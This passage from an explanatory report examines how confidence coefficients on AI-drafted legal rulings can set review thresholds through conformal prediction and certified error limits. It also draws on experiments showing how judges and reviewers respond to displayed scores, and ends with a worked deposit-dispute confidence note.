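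The remedy is to apply the threshold to audited error rates. In the audit of 10,000 drafts described earlier, the highest band had an average coefficient of 97%, but only 94% of the checked drafts were right. With reviewers who catch half the errors and spoil 1% of right rulings, the stated error probability of 3% is below the 5.9% threshold, while the audited 6% is just above it. The audit's interval for that error rate runs from 3.5% to 10.2%, so 200 checks with 12 errors aren't enough to decide whether a person should read the rest of a band of 7,000 drafts.

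An audit of easier cases can also understate the error rate on harder ones. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used the decision model Jev to compare AI-written answers. When Jev gave its choice a probability of at least 90%, it was wrong 2.1% of the time on the easier test, RewardBench, and 6.5% of the time on the harder one, JudgeBench. With the same fallible reviewers, the agency would release rulings with the first error rate and review rulings with the second.

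### Refusals and grants

A single threshold is right only if all errors are equally harmful. Wrongly refusing a disability claim may leave someone without an income, while wrongly granting one costs public money. Suppose a wrong refusal is as bad as the expense of 100 reviews, and a wrong grant is as bad as the expense of 20. If reviewers catch every error, a person should review refusals with a coefficient below 99% and grants with a coefficient below 95%. Saka recommends separate thresholds for the same reason.

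The costs also affect which outcome the system should draft. If no reviewer is available, expected cost is lowest if the system grants a claim whenever its chance of being valid exceeds the cost of a wrong grant divided by the sum of the two error costs. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) gives this rule for decisions with two outcomes. Here the threshold is 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%. A system that always drafts the likelier outcome would refuse a claim with a 30% chance of being valid, at an expected cost of 30 reviews. Granting it would have an expected cost of 14. However, an agency often cannot lawfully grant a claim that is probably invalid.

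Reviewers may run out of time before they have checked every ruling below the threshold. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a method for medical records in which clinicians check the least certain patients first. The system uses their decisions to update its confidence in similar cases, and it estimates how many errors remain among the unchecked patients. An agency whose claims differ in value should rank rulings by the probability of an error multiplied by its cost. Reviewers would then check a ruling with a 3% chance of a $100,000 error before one with a 30% chance of a $1,000 error.

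### Prediction sets

Instead of attaching a number to one outcome, a system can list every outcome that remains plausible. This list is a prediction set, and the usual method for building one is conformal prediction. Suppose an agency wants sets that contain the right outcome at least 90% of the time:

1. It takes 99 decided cases that the developer did not use for training.
2. For each case, it computes 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the outcome that turned out to be right. A high score means the system found the right outcome surprising.
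3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with n cases and a permitted miss rate of α, this is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, it lists every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.75, the set contains every outcome with a probability of at least 25%. If a file's probabilities are 84% for allowing the claim, 11% for allowing it in part and 5% for dismissing it, the set contains one outcome and the system can issue that ruling. If they are 48%, 40% and 12%, the set contains two outcomes and the file goes to a reviewer.

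The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case was equally likely to appear at any position among the old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are not calibrated or the system is poor, but a poor system produces larger sets, so more files go to a person.

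However, the 90% guarantee applies to all files taken together, and the agency needs to know the error rate among the files it automates. Suppose there are 1,000 files, each with two possible outcomes, and 600 of them get a set containing both. Those 600 sets must include the correct outcome. The guarantee still allows 100 sets to miss it, and all 100 would be among the 400 files whose set contains a single outcome. If the agency automates those 400 files, 25% of its automated rulings could be wrong.

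Coverage can also be poor for rare outcomes. In Saka's test set of European Court of Human Rights cases, 89.8% were violations, so a system that always returned only "violation" would almost reach 90% coverage while missing every case without a violation. Singh and colleagues tested 15 non-legal datasets and found that coverage of the rare outcome fell below 1% on the most imbalanced data. Computing a separate cut-off for each true outcome raised coverage of the rare outcome by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

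Even with separate cut-offs, a large share of one kind of ruling, such as grants, can be wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are valid, and the sets include the right ruling for 95% of valid claims and 95% of invalid ones. The system could wrongly grant the other 5% of invalid claims, which is 475 of 9,500. If it also granted all 500 valid claims, almost half of its automatic grants would be wrong.

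A set can also be empty if no outcome is probable enough. Singh and colleagues send such files to a person because they may be unusual. Saka's version adds the more likely outcome to an empty set, so the same file would proceed automatically.

### Certified error limits

An agency can instead set a limit on errors among the automated rulings themselves. The procedure, often called risk control, works as follows:

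1. The agency chooses the highest error rate it will accept, say 5%, and the risk it will take of exceeding that rate, say another 5%.
2. It takes decided cases that played no part in training.
3. For each possible cut-off on the coefficient, it counts the rulings at or above the cut-off and the errors among them.
4. From those two counts it calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate.
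5. It picks the cut-off that automates the most rulings while keeping the upper limit at or below 5%.

Suppose 300 rulings have a coefficient of at least 99%, and four are wrong. The upper limit on the error rate is about 3%, so this cut-off passes. Lowering the cut-off to 97% gives 500 rulings, of which 18 are wrong. The observed error rate is 3.6%, but the upper limit is 5.3%, so the agency can't use this cut-off. Trying many cut-offs makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so the calculation also has to allow for the search.

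More labelled cases allow more automation. *JEV-as-a-Judge* used a similarly cautious rule to decide when Jev should pass a question to a larger model. The rule typically sent 32% of questions to the larger model with 96 labelled examples, and 13% with 384.

A certified limit applies to a group's average error rate, while the cost threshold applies to each ruling. If 900 rulings have an error probability of 1% and 100 have one of 20%, the group's error rate is 2.9%. A 5% limit would allow all 1,000 to go out without review, but every threshold in the table above would send the 100 doubtful ones to a reviewer. The limit also doesn't cover the rulings that reviewers handle, as *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) acknowledges for its own version.

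Like prediction sets, certified limits assume that new cases resemble old ones. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) compares the main methods and notes that the basic ones use a fixed set of calibration cases. Newer methods can update as evidence arrives, but none that it compares accounts for both the age of the evidence and the reviewers' workload. If the law has changed since an agency set its limit, the certificate does not cover the agency's current cases.

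### Routing human rights cases

Saka tested both approaches on the 1,000 human rights cases by randomly splitting them in half 200 times, each time choosing the cut-offs on one half and testing them on the other.

| Method | Decided automatically | Accuracy of those rulings | Escaped errors, as a share of all cases | Would-be errors sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction sets, 95% target | 29.1% | 85.9% | 3.8% | 72.1% |
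| Certified limit of 5% | 14.0% | 96.8% | 0.5% | 96.3% |
| Certified limit of 10% | 19.6% | 96.2% | 1.1% | 92.5% |

The prediction sets met their target, but their automatic rulings were less accurate than always answering "violation". The certified limit of 5% did better. Under that limit, the system would decide 140 of 1,000 cases, get four or five of them wrong, and leave the other 860 to people.

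The 0.5% is a share of all cases, although Saka's summary describes it as a share of errors. Of the rulings the system would have got wrong, 3.7% did not reach a person. The other 96.3% did, but review prevents an error only if the reviewer notices it.

These figures come from the simple program that learned which words accompany a violation, which scored all 1,000 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored only the balanced sample of 200. The 96.8% is therefore evidence for the routing method, but it does not show how accurate either language model would be on the cases it decided alone.

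On the balanced sample, Opus 4.8's own estimates led to automatic decisions in 50.6% of cases, and escaped errors made up 7.3% of all cases. Combining its paragraph scores by formal rules cut automation to 21.5% and escaped errors to 4.7%. Fewer errors escaped because the combination decided fewer cases, but each of its automatic rulings was more likely to be wrong. Dividing escaped errors by automatic decisions gives an error rate of about 14% for the model alone and 22% for the combination. Saka calls the combination safer, which is true of total error but not of error per automated case. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats these as separate targets, and an agency has to say which one it is limiting.

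The 5% error limit failed in only 1.5% of splits for the common outcome, but in 46% for cases without a violation. Saka attributes these failures to the small number of such cases, about 75 per split, although half of the 102 in the test set is only 51. Scarcity alone doesn't explain the failures, because a valid procedure automates less when it has less evidence. Certifying a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 error-free rulings, so most splits could not have certified any cut-off for these cases, yet the engine apparently automated some of them. Part of the 46% may also be noise in the test halves, since one error among fewer than 20 automated rulings already exceeds 5%.

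The random splits also made the test easier than real use, because they mixed older and newer judgments in both halves. A court would have to set its limit using past cases and apply it to later ones.

### Two models that have to agree

Demir tried a routing rule, the agreement gate, that needs no coefficient. It accepts an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if the decision model pplx-decider picks the same one. In the test of missing legal authority, the gate cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% on 3,720 items. For the remaining wrong citations, both models chose the same wrong holding.

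Unnecessary reviews, where an item was flagged for a person although the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. They are only part of the workload, because items with no right holding on the list also need a person's attention, and Demir counts flagging them as correct. If 31% of the items lacked a right holding, as in the full set, the gate flagged between 35% and 44% of all items, compared with about 22% for Gemini alone.

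Demir scores each policy by k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews, where k is the number of unnecessary reviews that would be as bad as one wrong citation. The gate does better than Gemini alone once k exceeds about 1.1. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to review and cuts wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research, and argues that the lawyer or firm should choose how cautious the tool is, because the vendor doesn't bear the risk.

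### Reviewing the decisions that a model finds unlikely

All these rules pick out doubtful rulings made by a machine. In *Machines Finding Injustice*, Laqueur and Copus (2020) propose leaving decisions to judges and using a model to choose which rulings to review. They would train it on a court's past decisions, leaving out influences that should not matter, such as which judge heard the case, the time of day and whether the judge's football team had won. The model's prediction then approximates the share of the court's judges who would decide each way.

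The gap between the model's prediction and the actual decision is the decision's "degree of error". If the model gives an asylum claim a 95% chance of success and the judge grants it, the degree of error is 0.05. If the judge refuses it, the degree of error is 0.95 and the refusal goes near the top of the list for review. Where a higher court defers to the first judge, the suggested cut-off is higher, for example 0.8 instead of 0.5.

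In a sorting system, a confident mistake by the model becomes an error that no one reviews, while under Laqueur and Copus's proposal it causes an unnecessary review of a sound decision. The model can also give a much stronger warning about a judge's decision than about its own. A system that drafts the likelier of two outcomes never puts the error probability of its draft above 50%, but a judge's decision can have a degree of error of 95%. Neither arrangement catches a mistake that most of the court's judges would make, because the model learned from their decisions.

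*Statistical Precedent* (Copus, 2020) tested the idea on civil appeals in the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Copus trained a model on 16,357 cases decided between 1996 and 2010 and used it to predict reversals in 1,890 cases from 2011 and 2012. The predictions were well calibrated, but the AUROC was about 0.70, so the model ranked cases less well than the systems in Saka's test.

Copus then checked whether judges had dissented from the decisions that the model rated unlikely. Among published decisions with a degree of error above 70%, 29% had a dissent, compared with 17% (83 of 498) of all published decisions in the data. This is some evidence that the model identifies contestable decisions, but a dissent doesn't prove an error, and published decisions aren't a random sample.

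Copus proposes that the court circulate outlying decisions to judges outside the panel and put unpublished ones on a public list. Staff attorneys could draft rulings in cases where nearly all panels would agree, and judges would examine a draft closely only if it departed from the result those panels would reach. Judges disagree about cases near 50% because the law is unclear, so Copus would have the court publish its reasons in those cases and develop the law. An agency that sends every draft with a coefficient near 50% to a single reviewer may only get that reviewer's view of an open question. Copus also warns that the degree of error does not reflect what is at stake, so a large contract dispute at 60% may deserve attention before a small one at 70%.

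### Who bears the doubt

Showing a decision-maker how uncertain a case is can change the outcome. In *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims*, Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris (2020) observe that adjudicators are often surer than their evidence allows. In Canada, one adjudicator held two hearings hours apart for members of the same family and reached opposite conclusions on the same evidence. Software that displayed the uncertainty of each prediction could make adjudicators less confident. Whether this would help claimants depends on which side the law favours when the adjudicator is in doubt.

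Canadian law requires a claimant to show only "more than a mere possibility" of persecution, but the claimant must also prove that each supporting fact is more likely than not. Suppose a woman's former husband will try to kill her if she returns home, and the remaining question is whether the police would protect her. Courts often treat this as a fact she has to prove. If the evidence is thin, she loses, because only doubts about her assertion count. An adjudicator who was ready to believe her might refuse the claim after seeing how weak the prediction about the police is, but one who was ready to refuse it has no reason to reconsider, since the law permits refusal because of doubt.

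Evans Cameron has proposed a different test, under which the adjudicator accepts the claimant's account unless the best competing account is decidedly more persuasive. Doubt about whether the police would protect the woman then counts as much as doubt about whether they would fail her. If the evidence supports both accounts equally, she wins, so displaying uncertainty helps her. Evans Cameron and colleagues therefore argue that the law must change before such software could help refugees. Their argument is theoretical, and they report no experiment with adjudicators.

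The same problem affects a routing rule. Suppose an agency sends a reviewer a draft granting asylum because the draft's coefficient is only 55%. The review is supposed to catch a mistaken grant, but a reviewer who takes the 55% as a sign of weak evidence may refuse a claim that should succeed. In the cost formula, that refusal counts as a spoiled right ruling. If reviewers spoil 5% of the right grants they see instead of 1%, and still catch half the wrong ones, the threshold for review rises from 5.9% to 12.7%.

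## How reviewers respond to a displayed coefficient

Any threshold for review depends on how many errors reviewers catch and how many right rulings they spoil, and showing them the coefficient can change both. Experiments measure three outcomes that people often confuse:

- Trust follows the number when people accept a draft more often, or feel surer of it, because its coefficient is higher.
- Reliance is correct when they accept right rulings and reject wrong ones.
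- Final decisions are better when more rulings are right after review than would have been right without the coefficient.

The calibrated system described earlier marks 800 drafts 98% and 200 drafts 58%. Suppose each case has two possible outcomes, and a reviewer signs every draft marked 98% and reverses every draft marked 58%. The reviewer's trust then follows the coefficient exactly. The reviewer also appears to rely on the system well, accepting 784 of the 900 right drafts and rejecting 84 of the 100 wrong ones. But only 868 of the final rulings are right, and signing every draft would have given 900. When a draft is marked 58%, the opposite outcome has only a 42% chance of being right, so the low coefficient is a reason to read the file rather than reverse the draft.

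If the reviewer would have decided 800 cases correctly alone, the drafts and coefficients helped by raising that number to 868. However, the software would have decided more than 868 correctly without the reviewer.

*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) defines over-reliance as following a wrong prediction and under-reliance as rejecting a right one. It associates over-reliance with people who are unsure of themselves and under-reliance with people who are very sure. Researchers often measure reliance using cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) does. When the two agree from the start, the final answer doesn't show whose judgement the person relied on.

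### Confidence can rise without accuracy

People respond to a machine's stated certainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants received AI advice and rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the advice was correct made less difference (5.8 against 5.7). The effect sizes (partial eta squared, roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for) were 0.12 for the AI's certainty and 0.03 for its correctness.

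Merely receiving advice can also make people more confident. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), advice raised confidence by roughly 36 to 46 points, depending on the stakes. People also became less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong. A reviewer's confidence after reading a draft may therefore be little evidence that the draft is right.

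In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after the explanation, which raised only their confidence. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by copying its answers. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants.

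Reviewers may respond to the direction of the ruling as well as to the coefficient. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) varied the AI's confidence, accuracy and verdict, and reports the effect described in its title. If reviewers behave the same way, a high coefficient could lead them to accept a draft that clears someone but resist one that finds fraud. These experiments did not test judges reviewing draft rulings, so the size of any such effect in court is unknown.

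A system can also express its confidence in words, but "probably" may mean 60% to one reviewer and 85% to another. An agency that uses words would have to assign each word a range of percentages before it could audit them.

### A trial of prediction sets

The clearest evidence that a signal of uncertainty can improve decisions comes from prediction sets, which list every outcome that remains plausible. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 people online for three classification tasks that needed no expertise. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a prediction set, which was shorter when the model was more certain. The fixed lists and the prediction sets contained the right answer at about the same rate, and participants knew the rate.

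The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread among participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Task | Sets compared with no help | Sets compared with fixed lists | Accuracy of the model's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions in online comments | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
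| Types of names in sentences | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

Both groups received suggestions from the same model, so a difference in models does not explain the advantage over fixed lists. But the sets were also shorter on average, so the gain may come partly from having fewer answers to consider. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

Participants chose an answer from the set 92 to 99% of the time, almost exactly as often as the stated coverage implied. But on two of the three tasks, they were right less often than the model's first choice. In the emotion task, participants shown sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the model. They did better than the model only on the photographs, which they saw for less than a quarter of a second.

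One reason may be that the sets didn't show which answer the model gave the higher probability. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that this leaves no single best way to use a set. Suppose a system lists every outcome with a probability of at least 25%. A file with probabilities of 70% for allowing a claim, 26% for allowing it in part and 4% for dismissing it gets the same two-outcome set as a file with 48%, 40% and 12%. A reviewer might check that their own view is in the set, consider only the listed outcomes, or treat both as equally likely. On files like the first, a reviewer who picked between the two at random would choose the 26% outcome half the time.

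A set of possible rulings suits someone who wants to avoid the worst result, because that person can choose the ruling that would do the least harm if it proved wrong. A judge who has to follow the more persuasive argument usually can't choose this way, so the probabilities would be more informative to a judge than the set alone.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information should lead a person to reject it. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority's research lab, describes an experiment in which psychiatric clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients. The clinicians did about equally well with and without the software's recommendations, and in both cases worse than the software alone. When a recommendation was wrong, those who saw it did worse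 than those who didn't.

The same average can therefore hide help on some cases and harm on others. In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias "in its purest form" about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe, although the number of such errors was small. A court that uses drafts to clear a backlog might put its reviewers under similar time pressure.

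The opposite tendency, often called algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Barot describes forecasting tasks, such as predicting whether songs would succeed, in which people who had seen an algorithm err preferred human forecasts, even though these had up to twice the error rate. A reviewer who finds two bad drafts among those marked 98% might likewise stop trusting the rest, although a 98% coefficient implies about 16 errors in every 800 drafts.

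Expertise does not reliably prevent either reaction. In another study that Barot reviews, doctors with more expertise rated advice lower when they believed it came from AI, but bad advice made their diagnoses less accurate whether they thought it came from a machine or a person. Barot suggests that people may follow advice because they haven't yet formed their own view, rather than because they defer to machines. If so, the order in which a reviewer sees the file, the draft and the coefficient may matter more than the reviewer's opinion of AI.

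### Judges who receive risk scores

The best evidence about judges concerns criminal risk scores, which estimate what a defendant will do, not whether a ruling is right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and concluded that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the recommendations, and the review found no sign that judges rely too much on the scores.

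This section's strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, court officials called commissioners decided whether arrested people had to pay cash bail or could go free on a signature. In a random half of hearings, the commissioners saw the Public Safety Assessment, which scores from 1 to 6 the risk of failing to appear in court and the risk of new crime, and flags a risk of violence. A formula turned the scores and the flag into a recommendation.

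Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail against a recommendation of release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Release against a recommendation of cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |

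Judges agreed with the recommendation in 70% of the hearings where it was hidden, and showing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Most of the agreement among judges who saw the recommendation would therefore have occurred anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate at which those judges followed it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues could not directly measure whether decisions improved, because nobody knows how a person who received cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. But with random assignment, the two groups should contain equal shares of people who would have misbehaved, so the researchers could estimate the difference in error rates between the groups without knowing either rate. They found no significant difference. Always following the recommendation would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the commissioners,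 mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it.

An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions. It reported tentative evidence that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky. These shifts could offset each other in an overall average.

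The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found a clearer response to high scores. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% were released on a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. But across all scores, 28% of people whose commissioner saw the score and 27% of the others were involved in new criminal activity, a difference that was not statistically significant. Missed court dates and days in jail did not differ significantly either.

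Judges' trust varied with the score to some extent, but outcomes did not improve. Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. People with high and low scores failed to appear at surprisingly similar rates, so the score did little to distinguish between them. Only about 5% of people seemed to behave differently depending on the type of bail, so even perfect scores could have prevented little misconduct. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how judges would use a coefficient that reliably separated right rulings from wrong ones.

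A displayed number may have most influence in close cases, where even a weak one can decide the outcome. The Associated Press (2019) reported a hearing in which the defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over a fight with his fiancé, and had missed a court date. The commissioner called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with" the assessment, which favoured release. A single hearing is limited evidence of how reviewers generally respond.

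Other studies support the trial's findings but are less reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk tools was associated with small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of them had a serious risk of bias. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* attributes the limited effect of pretrial tools to judges ignoring them.

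Judges' responses may also change over time. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who become more responsive the more often they see a score. If real judges behave this way, a trial that shows the score in only half of the hearings could understate the effect of showing it in all of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite contrary evidence from Virginia, where the influence of recommendations declined over the years.

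A finished draft may influence a judge more than a risk score does, because ignoring a score takes almost no effort, while rejecting a draft means writing another ruling. The largest experiment on judges with a drafting assistant, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), did not test this. It randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to groups that differed in their access to an AI assistant and in their training. Access with targeted training corresponded to 6.3% more resolved cases a year in a district with typical exposure, and appeals fell slightly. But the groups did not differ in whether they saw a confidence coefficient, and appeal rates are a poor measure of error.

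### What a person adds to a calibrated system

A reviewer can improve on a calibrated system only by using information that the system lacked or failed to use. Hullman and colleagues explain that a person who knows nothing relevant beyond what the model used should make the best decisions by following the model's probabilities. If the person knows more, probabilities that are calibrated given the model's information can still be wrong given what the person knows.

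Suppose a system assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 draft rulings, and 90 of them are right. In ten of the cases, a key witness changed her account at a hearing that the software has no record of, and eight of those ten drafts are wrong. A reviewer who attended the hearings should treat those ten drafts as 20% likely to be right and the other 90 as about 98% likely. Reversing the ten would raise the number of right rulings from 90 to 96. A reviewer who had only the software's documents, and noticed nothing it had missed, could not identify those ten.

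Research on bail shows that information an algorithm does not use can help or mislead judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose case reports contained aggravating circumstances, which the algorithm did not take into account. The underperforming judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although that did little to predict misconduct.

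In the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, the human and the software consider the same written submissions, so the arbitrator has no evidence that the software lacks. The arbitrator can contribute legal experience and correct anything in the file that the software misread. The association's technology chief describes the human's role as to "review and validate" the AI's output, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*. An arbitrator who relies mainly on the draft and its summaries is unlikely to notice what the software missed.

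The reviewer also has to be good at the cases that are hard for the system. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) models a person who chooses between their own answer and the AI's, using both confidence levels, and studies how the choice improves when the AI gives its right answers higher confidence. Suppose a reviewer signs the 800 drafts marked 98% and decides the other 200 cases afresh. If the reviewer is right in 80% of those 200, the total is 944 right rulings, compared with the software's 900. If the reviewer is right in only half of them, the total falls to 884. The arrangement helps only if the reviewer is right in more than 58% of those cases.

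People are not necessarily accurate on the cases where a model is uncertain. Cresswell and colleagues found that participants working without help were also less accurate on the items for which the model produced larger prediction sets. If legal cases follow the same pattern, reviewers will often be least accurate on the files with the lowest coefficients.

### Hiding or showing the number

The argument for hiding the coefficient is that both high and low values can distort review. A reviewer who sees 98% may sign without reading, and one who sees 58% may look for a reason to reverse a correct ruling. Barot notes that departing from the algorithm can also seem risky if others attribute the decision to it. An official who overrules a draft marked 98% and turns out to be wrong will have more to explain than one who signed it.

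The parties may not notice if review becomes a formality. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They considered purely algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the human barely scrutinised it.

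The argument for showing the coefficient is that without it, every file looks equally reliable. The reviewer then spends as much time on a draft with a 2% chance of error as on one with a 42% chance. The following hypothetical rates for the 1,000 drafts put the two arguments on the same scale:

- Without the coefficient, reviewers catch half of all errors and spoil 1% of right rulings.
- With it, they catch only 10% of the errors among drafts marked 98% but spoil none of the right ones.
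- Among drafts marked 58%, they catch 75% of errors but spoil either 10% or 25% of right rulings.

| Wrong rulings after review | Coefficient hidden | Shown, 10% spoiled | Shown, 25% spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 drafts marked 98% | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| 200 drafts marked 58% | 43 | 33 | 50 |
| Total | 59 | 47 | 64 |

Showing the number helps in this example unless reviewers overturn more than about a fifth of the correct rulings marked 58%. Carelessly signing rulings marked 98% does little damage because few of them are wrong and reviewers stop overturning the correct ones. The damage would be much greater if the 98% were inflated. None of the experiments above measured these rates for legal drafts, so an agency would have to measure them itself, for example by hiding the coefficient in a random half of files and having a panel check the final rulings.

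### Showing it later, or using it only for routing

An agency could show the coefficient only after the reviewer has recorded a view. The number then can't influence the reviewer's first reading, but the draft still can, and it may have more influence. To avoid both influences, the reviewer would have to decide the case from the file before opening the draft, which would lose much of the time that automated drafting saves.

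Barot notes that having people decide before they see the AI's answer guards against over-reliance, but they may then be reluctant to abandon their first decision. The participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* answered first, and their final accuracy still fell far short of the AI's. Barot expects this order to work best when the person's first opinion is not yet firm.

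A trial with law students also suggests that working alone first may not always be better. Midwest Frontier AI reports that about 100 students at the University of Minnesota used AI either from the start or only as a final editor. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who used it early did better later, even after they lost access to it. However, the students were analysing legal materials, not deciding whether to accept a ruling.

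An agency could instead use the coefficient only to choose which files a person reads, without displaying it. To set the threshold, it can have people decide a set of cases unaided, then calculate how accurate the combined human and automated decisions would be at each possible value. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) used this design with 475 people and 1,918 examples, accepting the AI's rating when its confidence was above the threshold and the human rating when it was below.

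Reviewers who know that they receive only doubtful drafts can infer a low coefficient even when the number is hidden. If the agency sends them only the 200 drafts marked 58%, then 42% of the drafts they see are wrong, and they may become too ready to reverse. Adding 200 random drafts from those marked 98% would lower the share of wrong drafts to about 22%. This would double the number of files to read, but the added files can also serve as an audit sample if people also decide those cases without seeing the draft.

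## What a reviewer needs besides the number

A reviewer can confirm a draft ruling, correct one finding, ask the parties for more evidence or decide the case afresh. The reviewer can't tell from a coefficient of 72% which of these to choose, because files with quite different problems can receive the same coefficient.

| Possible reason for the 72% | Most useful response |
|---|---|
| Judges differ on an open question, and the draft takes the commonest view | Confirm the draft, unless the reviewer holds another view |
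| One finding is doubtful and the rest are nearly certain | Check that finding and correct it if it is wrong |
| The file lacks a document that would settle the outcome | Ask for the document |
| The system has had few cases of this kind to learn from | Decide the case afresh |

Lau and Biedermann compare a machine's confidence with an expert witness's. A witness who is "completely confident" is not necessarily easier to trust than one who is "quite confident", and both have to explain themselves. In 2020 Lau and Biedermann thought AI systems could not yet do this. Language models now write fluent explanations, but these may have no connection with the confidence number, so a reviewer needs information that someone can check.

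### The contents of a usable note

A confidence note should start with the reference outcome and the kind of case on which the agency tested the coefficient. If the agency tested it only on unpaid rent, a reviewer handling a deposit dispute has little reason to rely on it. The note should give the observed error rate as a count, because a percentage alone doesn't show how many files the agency checked. If checkers disagreed with 31 of 110 drafts, the true error rate is probably between 21% and 37%. If they disagreed with 3 of 11, which is almost the same percentage, the true rate is probably between 10% and 57%.

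The note should also identify the finding or legal question in doubt and the second most likely outcome. A system can supply both if it assigns a probability to each finding and each outcome. A draft marked 72% may have one serious alternative or several unlikely ones. If there is one serious alternative, the reviewer can go straight to the points where it differs from the draft. If the two orders differ by only $50, a close reading may not be worth the time.

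The facts that counted for and against a finding are harder to obtain. A language model can list them, but its list may leave out the ones that changed the probability. A developer can test the list by removing one fact from the file, running the system again and recording the change. If the probability of a finding rises from 76% to 93% without one email, that email counted against the finding. When two documents prove the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, so the developer also has to try removing both.

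Missing evidence needs a separate check, because a system can still report high confidence when a decisive fact is missing, as Jev did in the test that left out the customer's tier. The developer can list what each side has to prove and have the system match every item to a document in the file. The note then lists any item without a document. It can also list each rule that the draft states without a real statute or case to support it.

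### Two notes on one deposit dispute

Consider an invented tenancy law. A landlord who wants to keep part of a deposit must post an itemised list of the damage within 30 days after the tenant leaves. A landlord who misses the deadline must return the whole deposit. In one dispute over $1,800, the reviewer receives this note:

> Draft order: landlord to repay $1,200. Confidence: 72%.

The reviewer can sign the draft or read the whole file, and the note gives no help with either. A second version of the note covers the same draft:

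| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Draft order | Landlord repays $1,200 and keeps $600 for a damaged kitchen floor |
| Meaning of the 72% | Chance that a panel of three tribunal members would make the same order |
| Test record | 110 deposit disputes at this tribunal, all with coefficients of 65–80%; the panel disagreed with 31 drafts |
| Findings | List posted in time: 76%. Tenant damaged the floor: 97%. Repair cost $600: 98% |
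| Runner-up | Landlord repays the full $1,800: 26% |
| For posting in time | Landlord's copy of the list, dated day 28 |
| Against | Landlord's email of day 35, which promises that the list "will follow"; tenant's statement that no list arrived |
| Missing | The certificate of posting that the landlord's statement mentions |
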